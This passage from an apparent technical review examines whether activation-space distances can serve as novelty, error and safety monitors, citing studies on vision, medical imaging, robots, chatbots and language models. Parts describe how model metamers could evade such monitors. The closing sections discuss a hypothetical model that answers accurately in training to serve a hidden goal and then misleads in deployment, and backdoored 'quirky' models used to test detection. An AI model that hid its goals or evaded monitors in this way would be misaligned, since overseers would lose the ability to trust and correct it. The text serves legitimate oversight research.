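People often disagree about these choices, so no distance can match everyone's answers. If a share p of people prefer one picture, two people chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 for a 4-to-1 split. A distance that always picked the majority's answer would score 0.80, so a distance can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. The table shows averages over six sets of patches.

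| Source of the choice | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9% |
| AlexNet (an early image classifier), coordinates reweighted to fit human choices | 69.8% |
| AlexNet, unmodified | 68.9% |
| Best network trained without labels | 68.4% |
| Network with random weights | 64.3% |
| Distance between pixels | 63.2% |

AlexNet's distances score about halfway between pixel distances and people at matching human similarity judgments. With random weights, the network does little better than pixel distances, so the improvement comes mainly from training. Training without labels works almost as well as training with them.

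Fitting a network more closely to human choices did not always help. When Zhang, Isola and colleagues retrained all of AlexNet's weights on people's choices about artificial distortions, its agreement with people rose from 76.8% to 80.6% on new examples of those distortions but fell from 65.0% to 64.3% on the output of real image-processing programs.

They concluded that network features that are better for classification also better predict people's judgments of similarity. This did not hold for later classifiers. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023), Manoj Kumar and colleagues found in 2022 that the relationship can reverse, with more accurate classifiers matching people's choices less well.

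### Which kind of similarity?

Small patches were chosen to keep participants' attention on low-level appearance rather than on what a picture shows. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) tested a kind of similarity closer to everyday resemblance. They used an image generator to make three pictures from the same prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category. The pictures differed in pose, colour, layout or number of objects, and participants again chose which of two was more similar to the third.

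| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| PSNR, based on pixels | 57.1% |
| LPIPS | 70.7% |
| DISTS, another measure based on an older network | 86.0% |
| CLIP | 83.1% |
| DINO, a transformer trained without labels | 90.1% |
| DreamSim, three networks combined and tuned on such choices | 96.2% |

These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones. Fu and colleagues started with 100,000 triplets and kept only the 20,019 for which at least six people had voted and all had agreed. This filtering removed the ambiguous cases and guaranteed 100% human agreement on the rest.

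Selecting difficult cases has the opposite effect. In *JLD* (2026), which proposes a newer measure, ten people judged 40 trials on which existing measures disagreed. DISTS matched the majority in 14 of 26 trials, about as often as guessing would, and the new measure did so in 24 of 28. The study is tiny, but it shows that a measure can agree with people on clear cases and do little better than chance on contested ones, where a monitor's threshold usually falls.

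People can also switch between criteria for similarity, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues note. A red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. Tuning on Fu and colleagues' triplets improved most networks' agreement with people about distorted patches, but lowered agreement on THINGS, a collection of judgments mostly about what kind of object a picture shows. Anyone tuning a monitor's distances to match people therefore again has to decide which differences matter.

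When Fu and colleagues used sketches to search a collection of photographs, DINO and LPIPS tended to return photographs with white or grey backgrounds instead of photographs of the same subject, although DINO had matched 90% of people's choices about generated pictures. This supports the concern that a nearest-neighbour monitor will treat a sketch of a known object as new, even if it uses a network trained without labels.

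The layer that best matches human judgments also varies between models. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that agreement peaked in the final layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on pairs of images and text. Agreement at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a monitor reading a different layer would match human judgments.

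### Picking the odd one out

Psychologists often study how people group objects by showing them three pictures and asking which is most different from the other two. Researchers can apply this odd-one-out test to a network by computing the similarity of each pair and choosing the picture outside the most similar pair. Random guessing is right a third of the time.

THINGS contains 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people, about pictures of 1,854 objects. Because people disagree, no predictor can be more than about 66.7% accurate. SigLIP, a large model that matches images with text, scored 44.2%, about a third of the way from random guessing to that limit. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that making ImageNet classifiers larger makes them more accurate at classifying images but doesn't reliably make them better at predicting people's choices.

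*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) examines where the mismatch lies, using odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show objects from three different categories, fine triplets show three from the same category, and boundary triplets show two from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet. The table compares networks before and after AligNet, a procedure that adjusts them to match human judgments.

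| Triplets | Agreement among people | Original networks | After AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

The original networks did best on category boundaries and worst on coarse relations. ViT-B, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, scored 36.1% on coarse triplets, barely above guessing. Its activation vectors for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits, because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

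This is a natural result of training. A classifier has to separate its classes but can arrange them in any way, so it need not place tabby cats closer to other cats than to raccoons. A monitor that ranks unfamiliar objects by strangeness needs a sensible arrangement, because it compares distances across very different categories, but a monitor that reports only whether an object lies outside every known class may not need one. High agreement on boundary triplets doesn't show that this simpler monitor works, though, because those triplets came from ImageNet's own classes, which the classifiers had learned to separate.

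The networks' uncertainty also differed from people's. For each triplet, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues measured how close the network's three pairwise similarities were to each other, and compared this with how long people took to answer. On coarse triplets, the rank correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 for the original networks and between 0.48 and 0.51 after AligNet. The original networks' distances therefore poorly predicted which coarse comparisons people would find difficult.

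### Does a more human-like space detect anomalies better?

AligNet starts with a teacher model, which is SigLIP with a linear transformation fitted to the THINGS choices. The transformation raised SigLIP's accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%. The teacher labeled ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures, and other networks were trained to reproduce its labels. A linear transformation can only reweight and recombine what the activation vectors already contain, so much of the mismatch with people came from how the distance weighted and combined that information. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about missed anomalies.

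After AligNet training, networks classified pictures more accurately in 32 of 40 tests that provided only one labelled example per class. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. These are gains in robustness, meaning the classifier stays correct on unusual inputs, and they don't show that distances became better at flagging those inputs. A network that handles unusual pictures well may even place them closer to ordinary ones.

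*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, an earlier study by Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), tested anomaly detection directly. It also fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS choices, but added a penalty for disturbing each picture's nearest neighbours. The method is called gLocal because it changes the global arrangement of the pictures and preserves the local one. The monitor treated one class as normal and all others as anomalies, and scored each picture by its similarity to the five closest normal ones. The table shows the AUROC before and after the transformation for three versions of CLIP, which differ in their training data.

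| Training data | CIFAR-100, ordinary test | CIFAR-100, new subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| WebImageText | 0.914 → 0.972 | 0.737 → 0.871 |
| LAION-400M | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.911 → 0.927 |
| LAION-2B | 0.988 → 0.990 | 0.897 → 0.939 |

The second test groups CIFAR-100's classes into 20 broad categories of five. The monitor is given three classes from a category as normal examples, and must accept the other two as normal while rejecting everything outside the category. Human judgments helped most on this test, because people group different members of a category together. The same grouping would be a disadvantage for a monitor meant to report every new type of animal, because it would move unseen animals closer to known ones.

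The improvements didn't extend to networks trained only on ImageNet. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues suggest that those networks may not represent the concepts people use to organise objects, in which case no linear transformation could recover them.

Closer agreement with people can make detection worse. Without the penalty, the transformation raised the LAION-2B network's odd-one-out accuracy from 47.5% to 60.5%, but lowered its average AUROC across all the anomaly tests from 0.948 to 0.931. With the penalty, accuracy was almost the same (60.4%), and the AUROC rose to 0.967. The unrestricted transformation probably lowered the AUROC because it rearranged local neighbourhoods. In another version of CLIP, only 12% of pictures kept their original nearest neighbour under this transformation, compared with 76% under gLocal. A nearest-neighbour monitor depends on those neighbourhoods, and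 the THINGS triplets, which show random combinations of objects, contain little information about them.

Tuning on Fu and colleagues' more visual judgments also has mixed effects. *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations* reports strong gains on many tasks but losses on some natural-image tasks where the original networks already did well.

### Images that match only for the network

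Distances can match people's judgments on average for a selected set of pictures and still be very wrong for others. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for such errors directly by making model metamers. A model metamer is an input that differs from a natural one but produces nearly the same activations at some layer of a network.

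1. Run a natural picture through the network and record its activation vector at one layer.
2. Start with an image of random noise and compute its activation vector at the same layer.
3. Adjust the noise image's pixels repeatedly to shrink the distance between the two vectors, leaving the network unchanged.

The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original picture and its activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of two random pictures match each other. The correlation between the matched activations was typically close to 1. Participants then sorted natural pictures and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

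Participants recognised many metamers from early layers. For late layers, their accuracy fell almost to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image networks in the main tests, five of which were trained on larger datasets. Each experiment had 21 or 22 participants. Networks trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture had the same problem. Two speech-recognition networks produced metamers that sounded like noise, and participants could rarely identify the word.

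This is strong evidence that two inputs can be close in activation space without looking alike to a person. Metamers are an extreme form of feature collapse, and they violate the left-hand inequality of the two-sided condition from the first section. The right-hand inequality can also fail, because adversarial changes too small for people to see can drastically alter a network's answer.

A monitor that measures Euclidean distance at the matched layer would probably accept a noise-like metamer as an ordinary picture. Monitoring later layers would not help, because a match at one layer carries forward. Activations at earlier layers generally still differ, which is another reason to monitor several depths. Mahalanobis distance might also catch some metamers at the matched layer, since it magnifies small mismatches in directions where normal data barely vary, and such mismatches can exist even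 when the correlation is close to 1.

Metamers also come from a deliberate search, so they show which inputs a network can confuse but not how often it confuses natural ones. They matter most if someone is trying to evade the monitor, and less if the concern is an unfamiliar animal or a dirty lens.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify pictures correctly despite changes designed to mislead it, made metamers easier for people to recognise. But late-layer metamers remained harder to recognise than natural pictures in every network tested. Feather and colleagues also found that people tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did. Much of what each network ignores is therefore specific to that network. A monitor could use this by comparing activations in two different networks, though an attacker with access to both could search for an image that matches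 in each.

### From similarity to novelty

Whether a person finds something novel depends on how it compares with everything they have encountered, and a distance compares only two things at a time. Even a distance that matched every human judgment of similarity would therefore need a rule for combining many comparisons into a novelty score.

Even if distances reflect similarity perfectly, which of two objects counts as more novel can depend on how the distances are combined. Suppose a person has seen 100 objects. New object A is 2 units from one of them and 8 units from the other 99, while new object B is 4 units from all 100. B is more novel by distance to the nearest neighbour (4 compared with 2), but A is more novel by average distance (7.94 compared with 4). Forced-choice and odd-one-out tests can't show which rule people follow, because participants never judge an object against a whole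 collection. People also forget some of what they have seen and give some examples more weight than others.

Creativity researchers often score originality automatically by measuring the distance between two text vectors. For example, someone suggests uses for a brick, and a program measures how far each suggestion lies from the word "brick". Even if this score matched experts' ratings well, that would be little evidence about novelty monitors, because the score compares an answer with the question rather than with earlier answers. "Doorstop" gets the same score the first time someone suggests it as the thousandth. An irrelevant answer can also lie far from "brick" without being original. Comparing each suggestion with a stored collection of earlier ones would be closer to what a monitor does.

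*Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition* (Huang, Prijatelj and colleagues, 2022) used human reaction times to study novelty. Open-set recognition means classifying known objects while rejecting unknown ones. Participants saw a row of five pictures from one class and had to find the first picture of that class in a second row. Huang and colleagues collected 211,074 reaction times for 40 ImageNet classes. The times varied widely between individual pictures but little between classes.

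They then trained a network that can answer at any of five depths. An extra term in the training objective favored early answers on pictures that people found quickly and late answers on those that took people longer. The network had learned 293 classes, and the test included 42 others. The table shows the share of unknown objects it rejected and the share of known objects it labelled correctly.

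| Training objective | Unknown objects rejected | Known objects labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| With an earlier method of using reaction times | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| With answer depth matched to reaction times | 54.2% | 36.5% |

Both figures improved in the last row, so the network didn't just reject more of everything. The earlier method also used reaction times but gained far less, which suggests that much of the improvement depends on how the new objective controls the depth at which the network answers.

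The experiment shows that human data can help a network reject unknown objects. It doesn't show that people's sense of novelty matches activation distance, because the participants saw only known classes and the network rejected objects based on its confidence. The participants' reaction times measured how hard it was to find a familiar object among others, which can depend on clutter or an odd camera angle as much as on unfamiliarity. To test the match directly, researchers could ask people who had studied the known classes to rate the novelty of pictures from the 42 unknown classes, then correlate those ratings with each picture's distance from the known examples.

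## Does a high score warn of error or harm?

People usually install a monitor to prevent errors or harm, so unfamiliar inputs matter mainly as a warning sign. A doctor wants to know when a classifier's diagnosis is wrong, a robot's operator wants to know when the robot is about to fail, and a company that runs a chatbot wants to catch harmful requests. A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can miss any of these problems when the input is familiar, and it may also flag inputs that cause none of them.

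### Wrong answers

A novelty detector and an error detector should agree on only two of the four possible cases.

| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Both should accept it | Only the error detector should flag it |
| Novel input | Only the novelty detector should flag it | Both should flag it |

Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They paired three image collections with new classes, altered pictures and adversarial images, and ran two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 tests. They knew which pictures were anomalous, so they simulated a detector that flagged exactly those. Even with new classes, this detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most tests, because it accepted familiar pictures that the network had mislabelled. With altered and adversarial pictures, it missed more errors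 and also flagged many pictures that the network had labelled correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-guided landing, also calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

The share of a classifier's errors that a novelty detector catches depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of familiar pictures and every picture of a new object, because it has no label for new objects. In a test with equal numbers of each, a perfect novelty detector catches 95% of the errors. If only one picture in a hundred shows a new object, 10,000 pictures contain 100 new objects and 495 mislabelled familiar ones, so the same detector catches 17% of the errors.

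A small example shows why the two goals need different scores. Suppose activation vectors have one coordinate, and two equally common classes follow Gaussians with means −2 and 2 and variance 1. An input at 0 is two standard deviations from both means, and the classifier has a 50% chance of misclassifying it. An input at 6 is four standard deviations from the nearest mean, so it is more unusual by Mahalanobis distance. But if it belongs to one of the two classes, the classifier's chance of error is 1/(1 + e²⁴), or about 4 in 100 billion. The large distance is a useful warning only if the input might belong to neither class.

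In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared how well scores from several research fields catch errors. They ranked images from most to least trusted, computed the error rate among the images above a cut-off, and averaged that rate over every possible cut-off. Suppose a classifier gets one of four images wrong. If the wrong one ranks last, the error rates for the top one, two, three and four images are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 6%. If it ranks third, they are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 15%.

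The table gives this average for a vision transformer that classifies CIFAR-100's pictures. Lower is better.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen subtypes of known categories | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted pictures | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New objects from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New objects from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
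| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis distance helped only with some new classes, and only slightly. Those tests also favoured it, because Jaeger and colleagues left out misclassified familiar pictures to focus on new objects. Across all their datasets, no published method beat the simple softmax scores over a realistic range of causes of error. This agrees with the ImageNet-OOD results, in which the maximum softmax probability was the best of nine scores at catching errors.

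They also found that rounding may have made distances look better than the softmax score in other studies. When a network is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of its top probabilities to exactly 1, which erases their ranking. In detecting the transformer's errors on CIFAR-10, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.949 with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.859 with 32-bit.

Catching errors also calls for different reference data than detecting novelty. One network that Guérin and colleagues tested mislabels 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. Those pictures belong in the reference data for a novelty detector but not for an error detector. The researchers tried leaving such pictures out of the data for a monitor that draws a box around each class's training vectors and flags anything outside. The average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of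 alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

### Medical images

A score that detects unfamiliar medical images can be poor at detecting wrong diagnoses, and vice versa. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They then tested 16 scores on ordinary images and on 478 images that contained rulers or annotations. The table shows the AUROC of two scores for detecting these unfamiliar marks and for detecting wrong diagnoses.

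| Images and network | Marks: softmax probability | Marks: Mahalanobis | Wrong diagnoses: softmax probability | Wrong diagnoses: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet-18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better at finding the marks and worse at finding wrong diagnoses. On ultrasound images, it identified wrong diagnoses little better than random guessing. These distances come from an early layer, where such marks are easiest to detect, but Anthony and Kamnitsas report the same weakness at every layer they tried. The test sets were small, with about 55 ordinary ultrasound images, so modest differences between scores may be due to chance.

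They removed the marks from all 478 images and compared the classifiers' diagnoses before and after. Some marks had made a classifier more confident, which explains why the softmax probability could not detect them. Some had also turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one. Such a diagnosis counts as a success, but the classifier may fail at another hospital where rulers appear with different conditions. Keeping only the high-confidence diagnoses of marked images raised the share that were right only because of the mark. A monitor can therefore do well at catching errors in one test while passing answers that are right for bad reasons.

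Filtering by distance alone sometimes left a less accurate set of diagnoses than not filtering. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend discarding unfamiliar images and then low-confidence diagnoses. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate and depended less on the marks, but the combined filter discarded more images.

Rulers are also an easy kind of novelty to detect by distance. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that Mahalanobis methods tend to do well when an image's context changes but poorly when its meaning changes, so a monitor that uses them may flag a ruler but miss an unfamiliar disease.

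### False statements by language models

A language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify bad answers from two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on eleven datasets of summaries and questions. On each dataset, they rejected the highest-scoring answers first and measured how quickly the quality of the remaining answers improved. On their scale, 0 is equivalent to rejecting answers at random, and 1 to rejecting them in perfect order from worst to best.

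The usual method averages the activation vectors of all the tokens in an answer and measures how far that average is from the reference data. On most datasets it scored about 0 or below. On school mathematics problems it carried some information, but less than the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

Vazhentsev and colleagues improved results by averaging distances computed for each token and by taking the reference tokens only from good answers. The second change raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3 on a set of medical questions and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Because the best layer varied between tasks, they also trained a linear regression to predict answer quality from the distances at every layer. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, using relative Mahalanobis distance.

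| Questions | Answer probability | Regression on distances | Regression on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| CoQA (reading comprehension) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |

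Adding distances helped a lot on MMLU and GSM8k, made almost no difference on TriviaQA, and slightly hurt on SciQ and CoQA. The gains also depended on having training examples from the same kind of task. When the regression was trained only on the other datasets, its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below the answer probability's score. A different way of combining distance and probability scored 0.283 and ranked first on average in this harder test.

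By this stage the score no longer measures novelty in the ordinary sense, because its reference set consists of good answers and the regression is trained on answers with quality ratings. The results show that a monitor can use such ratings to extract information about truth from distances, but they don't show that false statements look unfamiliar. A popular misconception may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, so there is little reason to expect it to be far from ordinary text.

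### Failed robot tasks

Vision-language-action models, which control a robot based on camera images and a written instruction, often succeed at tasks they weren't trained on. According to *SAFE* (2025), their success rates are as high as 80–90% on tasks from their training and 30–60% on unseen ones. A perfect novelty detector would stop every attempt at an unseen task, including the 30–60% that would have succeeded.

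The SAFE method instead trains a small network on activation vectors from successful and failed attempts. The researchers compared this network with distance scores computed from the same examples. Each score was the distance to vectors from successful attempts minus the distance to vectors from failed ones, so a high score meant the robot's current state resembled past failures more than past successes. The table shows the AUROC for detecting failed attempts, averaged over four combinations of model and simulator.

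| Score | Tasks used in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 0.809 | 0.696 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| SAFE, judging each moment separately | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, with a memory of earlier moments | 0.823 | 0.770 |

On average, the distances did almost as well as the trained detectors on familiar tasks but fell further behind on unseen ones. The results varied widely. With one model, Mahalanobis distance slightly beat both versions of SAFE on unseen tasks (0.743 against 0.733 for the better one). In another simulator, which had only one unseen task for each type of robot, it reached 0.528 while the better version of SAFE reached 0.848. Plots of one model's activation vectors suggest why a trained detector can carry over to new tasks. Failed attempts at different tasks gathered in the same region,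 so a detector could learn to recognize that region instead of measuring how far an attempt is from normal.

Collecting examples of failure can be impractical because a robot can fail in so many ways, such as dropping an object early or late, placing it at a tilt, or never picking it up. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore developed FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successes. Its best score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn observations of successful attempts into Gaussian noise. The score is high when the network maps a new observation unusually far from the centre of that noise.

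They compared this learned score, logpZO, with a simpler one, the distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres. In simulation, logpZO was among the top three of nine scores in 11 of 16 comparisons, and the cluster distance in 3. The gap was smaller on real robots, where logpZO was in the top three in 9 of 12 comparisons and the cluster distance in 7. The best scores averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, so detection without examples of failure works, but far from perfectly. In the *SAFE* tests, logpZO did worse than a simple distance, averaging 0.710 on unseen tasks compared with 0.739 for cosine nearest neighbours.

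Xu and colleagues set each threshold using successful attempts, so that few successes would cause an alarm. This worked in simulation even after they moved the camera. On real robots, they changed the starting conditions by crumpling a towel or using a towel of a different colour. With thresholds from the original conditions, most scores performed worse, and some flagged nearly every attempt, including successful ones. Thresholds based on successes in the new conditions helped, but someone has to notice the change and collect those successes. Some alarms on successful attempts were still reasonable, since successes in the new conditions were often slow or jerky.

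### Asking whether an anomaly matters

A distance can also be useful without indicating danger if a system uses it only to decide when to look more closely. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues built such a system for drones and cars in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024).

1. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model converts the description into a vector.
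2. The monitor compares this vector with the closest ones from earlier safe operation. It raises an alarm if the scene is less familiar than 95% of those earlier scenes.
3. The alarm calls a larger language model, which reads the description and decides whether the robot should continue or switch to a fallback, such as landing in a field.
4. While it waits for the decision, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach each available fallback.

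The last step matters because the larger model is slow. Computing the vector on a drone's onboard computer took about 0.03 seconds, while remote queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 took about 3 and 19 seconds. In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the fallback that the larger model selected, while a planner that looked for a path only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15% of flights. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm, and the larger model correctly allowed the landing. When another drone occupied the landing pad, the larger model diverted the first one.

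Sinha and colleagues evaluated the two stages separately. In a driving simulator, a monitor that used vectors from a 7-billion-parameter language model detected 95% of dangerous scenes and flagged 5% of normal ones. It received error-free descriptions of the objects in each scene. Every anomaly in the test was dangerous, so the test could not show how often harmless novelty causes an alarm. A monitor that used CLIP's vectors for the camera images detected 86%, also with 5% false alarms. But its false alarm rate rose to 57% when the reference images came only from routes without any of the dangerous objects, because it flagged unfamiliar streets as anomalies.

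The larger model, GPT-4, was tested on scenes written for an air taxi that contained harmless or dangerous anomalies. When it reasoned in writing first, it called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. When it answered immediately, the rates were 65% and 6%. A more accurate model would reduce unnecessary fallbacks, but it could not help with a danger that looks familiar, because the low distance would never trigger it.

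### Harmful requests

Researchers have also used distances to filter requests to chatbots. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a monitor could detect harmful requests without having seen any. The reference data were prompts from conversations in which people asked an assistant for help, and the anomalies were prompts from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies.

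The score was a variant of relative Mahalanobis distance:

S(v) = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ) − (v − μ)ᵀ D⁻¹ (v − μ),

where v is the prompt's activation vector, μ and Σ are the average and covariance matrix of the reference vectors, and D keeps only the variances from Σ and sets every other entry to zero. The subtraction removes whatever is unusual about each coordinate on its own and leaves what is unusual about their combination. Suppose two coordinates have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, −1) breaks the usual pattern and scores 20 − 2 = 18. The point (5, 5) follows the pattern but is extreme in both coordinates, and it scores about 26 − 50 = −24. The score therefore rates (5, 5) as more ordinary than the average itself, which scores 0.

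The best AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. Giving the detector ten harmful prompts as examples raised the AUROC to 0.94. With ten examples, a model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times its size reached without them.

This test can't show that the distance responds to harm. The helpful and harmful prompts came from people with different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone and topic, and the test included no unusual but harmless prompts. The paper presents the method as a way to detect anything unlike the reference data, including strange or off-topic requests. Newer detectors also learn from harmless inputs alone. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes JailDAM as modeling these inputs with a network that compresses and reconstructs them, and using the reconstruction error as its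 anomaly score.

For any such detector, a low overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some kinds of request. Suppose a chatbot receives 97,900 ordinary requests and 2,000 equally harmless ones in a language that is rare in the reference data. If the detector blocks 1% of the ordinary requests and half of those in the rare language, its overall false-alarm rate is only about 2%. A convincing test would therefore report false-alarm rates separately for rare languages, specialist subjects, odd formatting and harmless questions about dangerous topics.

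### When danger is rare

Even an accurate alarm is usually wrong when danger is rare. If a share p of inputs is dangerous, and the monitor flags a share t of dangerous inputs and a share f of safe ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

p · t / (p · t + (1 − p) · f).

The table applies this to 100,000 scenes, using the best detection rates from Sinha and colleagues' driving test, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05. The numbers of dangerous scenes are hypothetical.

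| Dangerous scenes | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

The monitor's AUROC is the same in every row because it compares dangerous scenes with safe ones regardless of how common each is. A benchmark with equal numbers of both is therefore a poor guide to how often an alarm will be real in use. With 100 dangerous scenes, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% before half of the alarms were real.

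A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the larger language model reviews every alarm and performs as it did in the air-taxi test, approving 89% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. With 100 dangerous scenes, it reviews 5,090 descriptions instead of 100,000, and about 85 real alarms and 500 false ones remain. The share of real alarms rises from 1.9% to 14%, but the system misses ten more dangerous scenes. This calculation assumes that the larger model does equally well on the scenes that the distance misclassified, which may be optimistic.

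Whether 52 false alarms for each real one are too many depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm makes a drone slow down for a few seconds, preventing one crash easily justifies 52 delays. If an alarm triggers an emergency landing or blocks a customer's request, operators may raise the threshold or switch the monitor off.

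## Can activation distances reveal that a language model is behaving unusually?

A language model can give an ordinary-looking answer for an unusual reason. It might get an exam question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, or because its training rewarded it for hiding what it knows. A monitor that checks only for strange inputs or strange outputs would treat the two cases alike.

### Ordinary outputs with unusual causes

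Paul Christiano described this problem in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). His main example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will record. In its training examples, whenever the cameras show a diamond in place, the diamond really is there. The model is then given a case in which a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted footage looks the same as on any other night, so anyone who checks only the footage will conclude that the diamond is safe. But the image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, not because the diamond stayed in place as it normally does.

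Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging inputs for which the usual explanation accounts for little of what a model outputs. Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output. If the model predicts footage, for example, f(x) could measure how clearly that footage shows a diamond. Let E[f] be the average of f over a set of trusted examples, where some explanation accounts for why f varies. The monitor should flag a new input x* if the same explanation accounts for little of the difference f(x*) − E[f], even if f(x*) is an ordinary value.

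Detecting unusual behavior is different from detecting unfamiliar inputs. As ARC points out, a model can process an outlier normally or a typical input abnormally. The most worrying case is a model that answers accurately during training because accuracy serves some hidden goal, then gives misleading answers in deployment to serve the same goal. Detecting this change would allow people to shut the model down and retrain it, although in some situations the warning could come too late.

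The proposal has a large gap, because nobody has an adequate definition of "explanation" for a large network. Researchers instead measure how far each new activation vector is from vectors recorded on trusted examples, assuming that unusual processing produces unusual vectors.

Testing the assumption requires models with a known abnormal mechanism. ARC recommends backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger. The monitor has to recognise the trigger when it appears, which ARC expects to be far easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger.

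### Alice and Bob

In December 2023 the research group EleutherAI published a set of "quirky" language models, which answer as accurately as they can when a prompt names Alice and follow an unreliable rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a statement is true, and Bob's rule adds 1 to the first digit of every sum, so that 12 + 14 becomes 36. Alice and Bob disagree about "12 + 14 = 26" and "12 + 14 = 36". Both call "12 + 14 = 31" false, although the model uses a different method for each.

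Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether distances could tell the two methods apart.

1. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each task separately. The tasks covered arithmetic, city populations, hemispheres, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The training data included both characters and questions of every difficulty.
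2. They built a trusted set from Alice's questions in the easiest quarter of the data.
3. They recorded the activation vectors for these questions at various layers, and computed the average and covariance matrix for each layer.
4. They took new questions from the hardest quarter, some for Alice and some for Bob, and computed each one's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average.
5. They measured how well the distance separated Bob's questions from Alice's.

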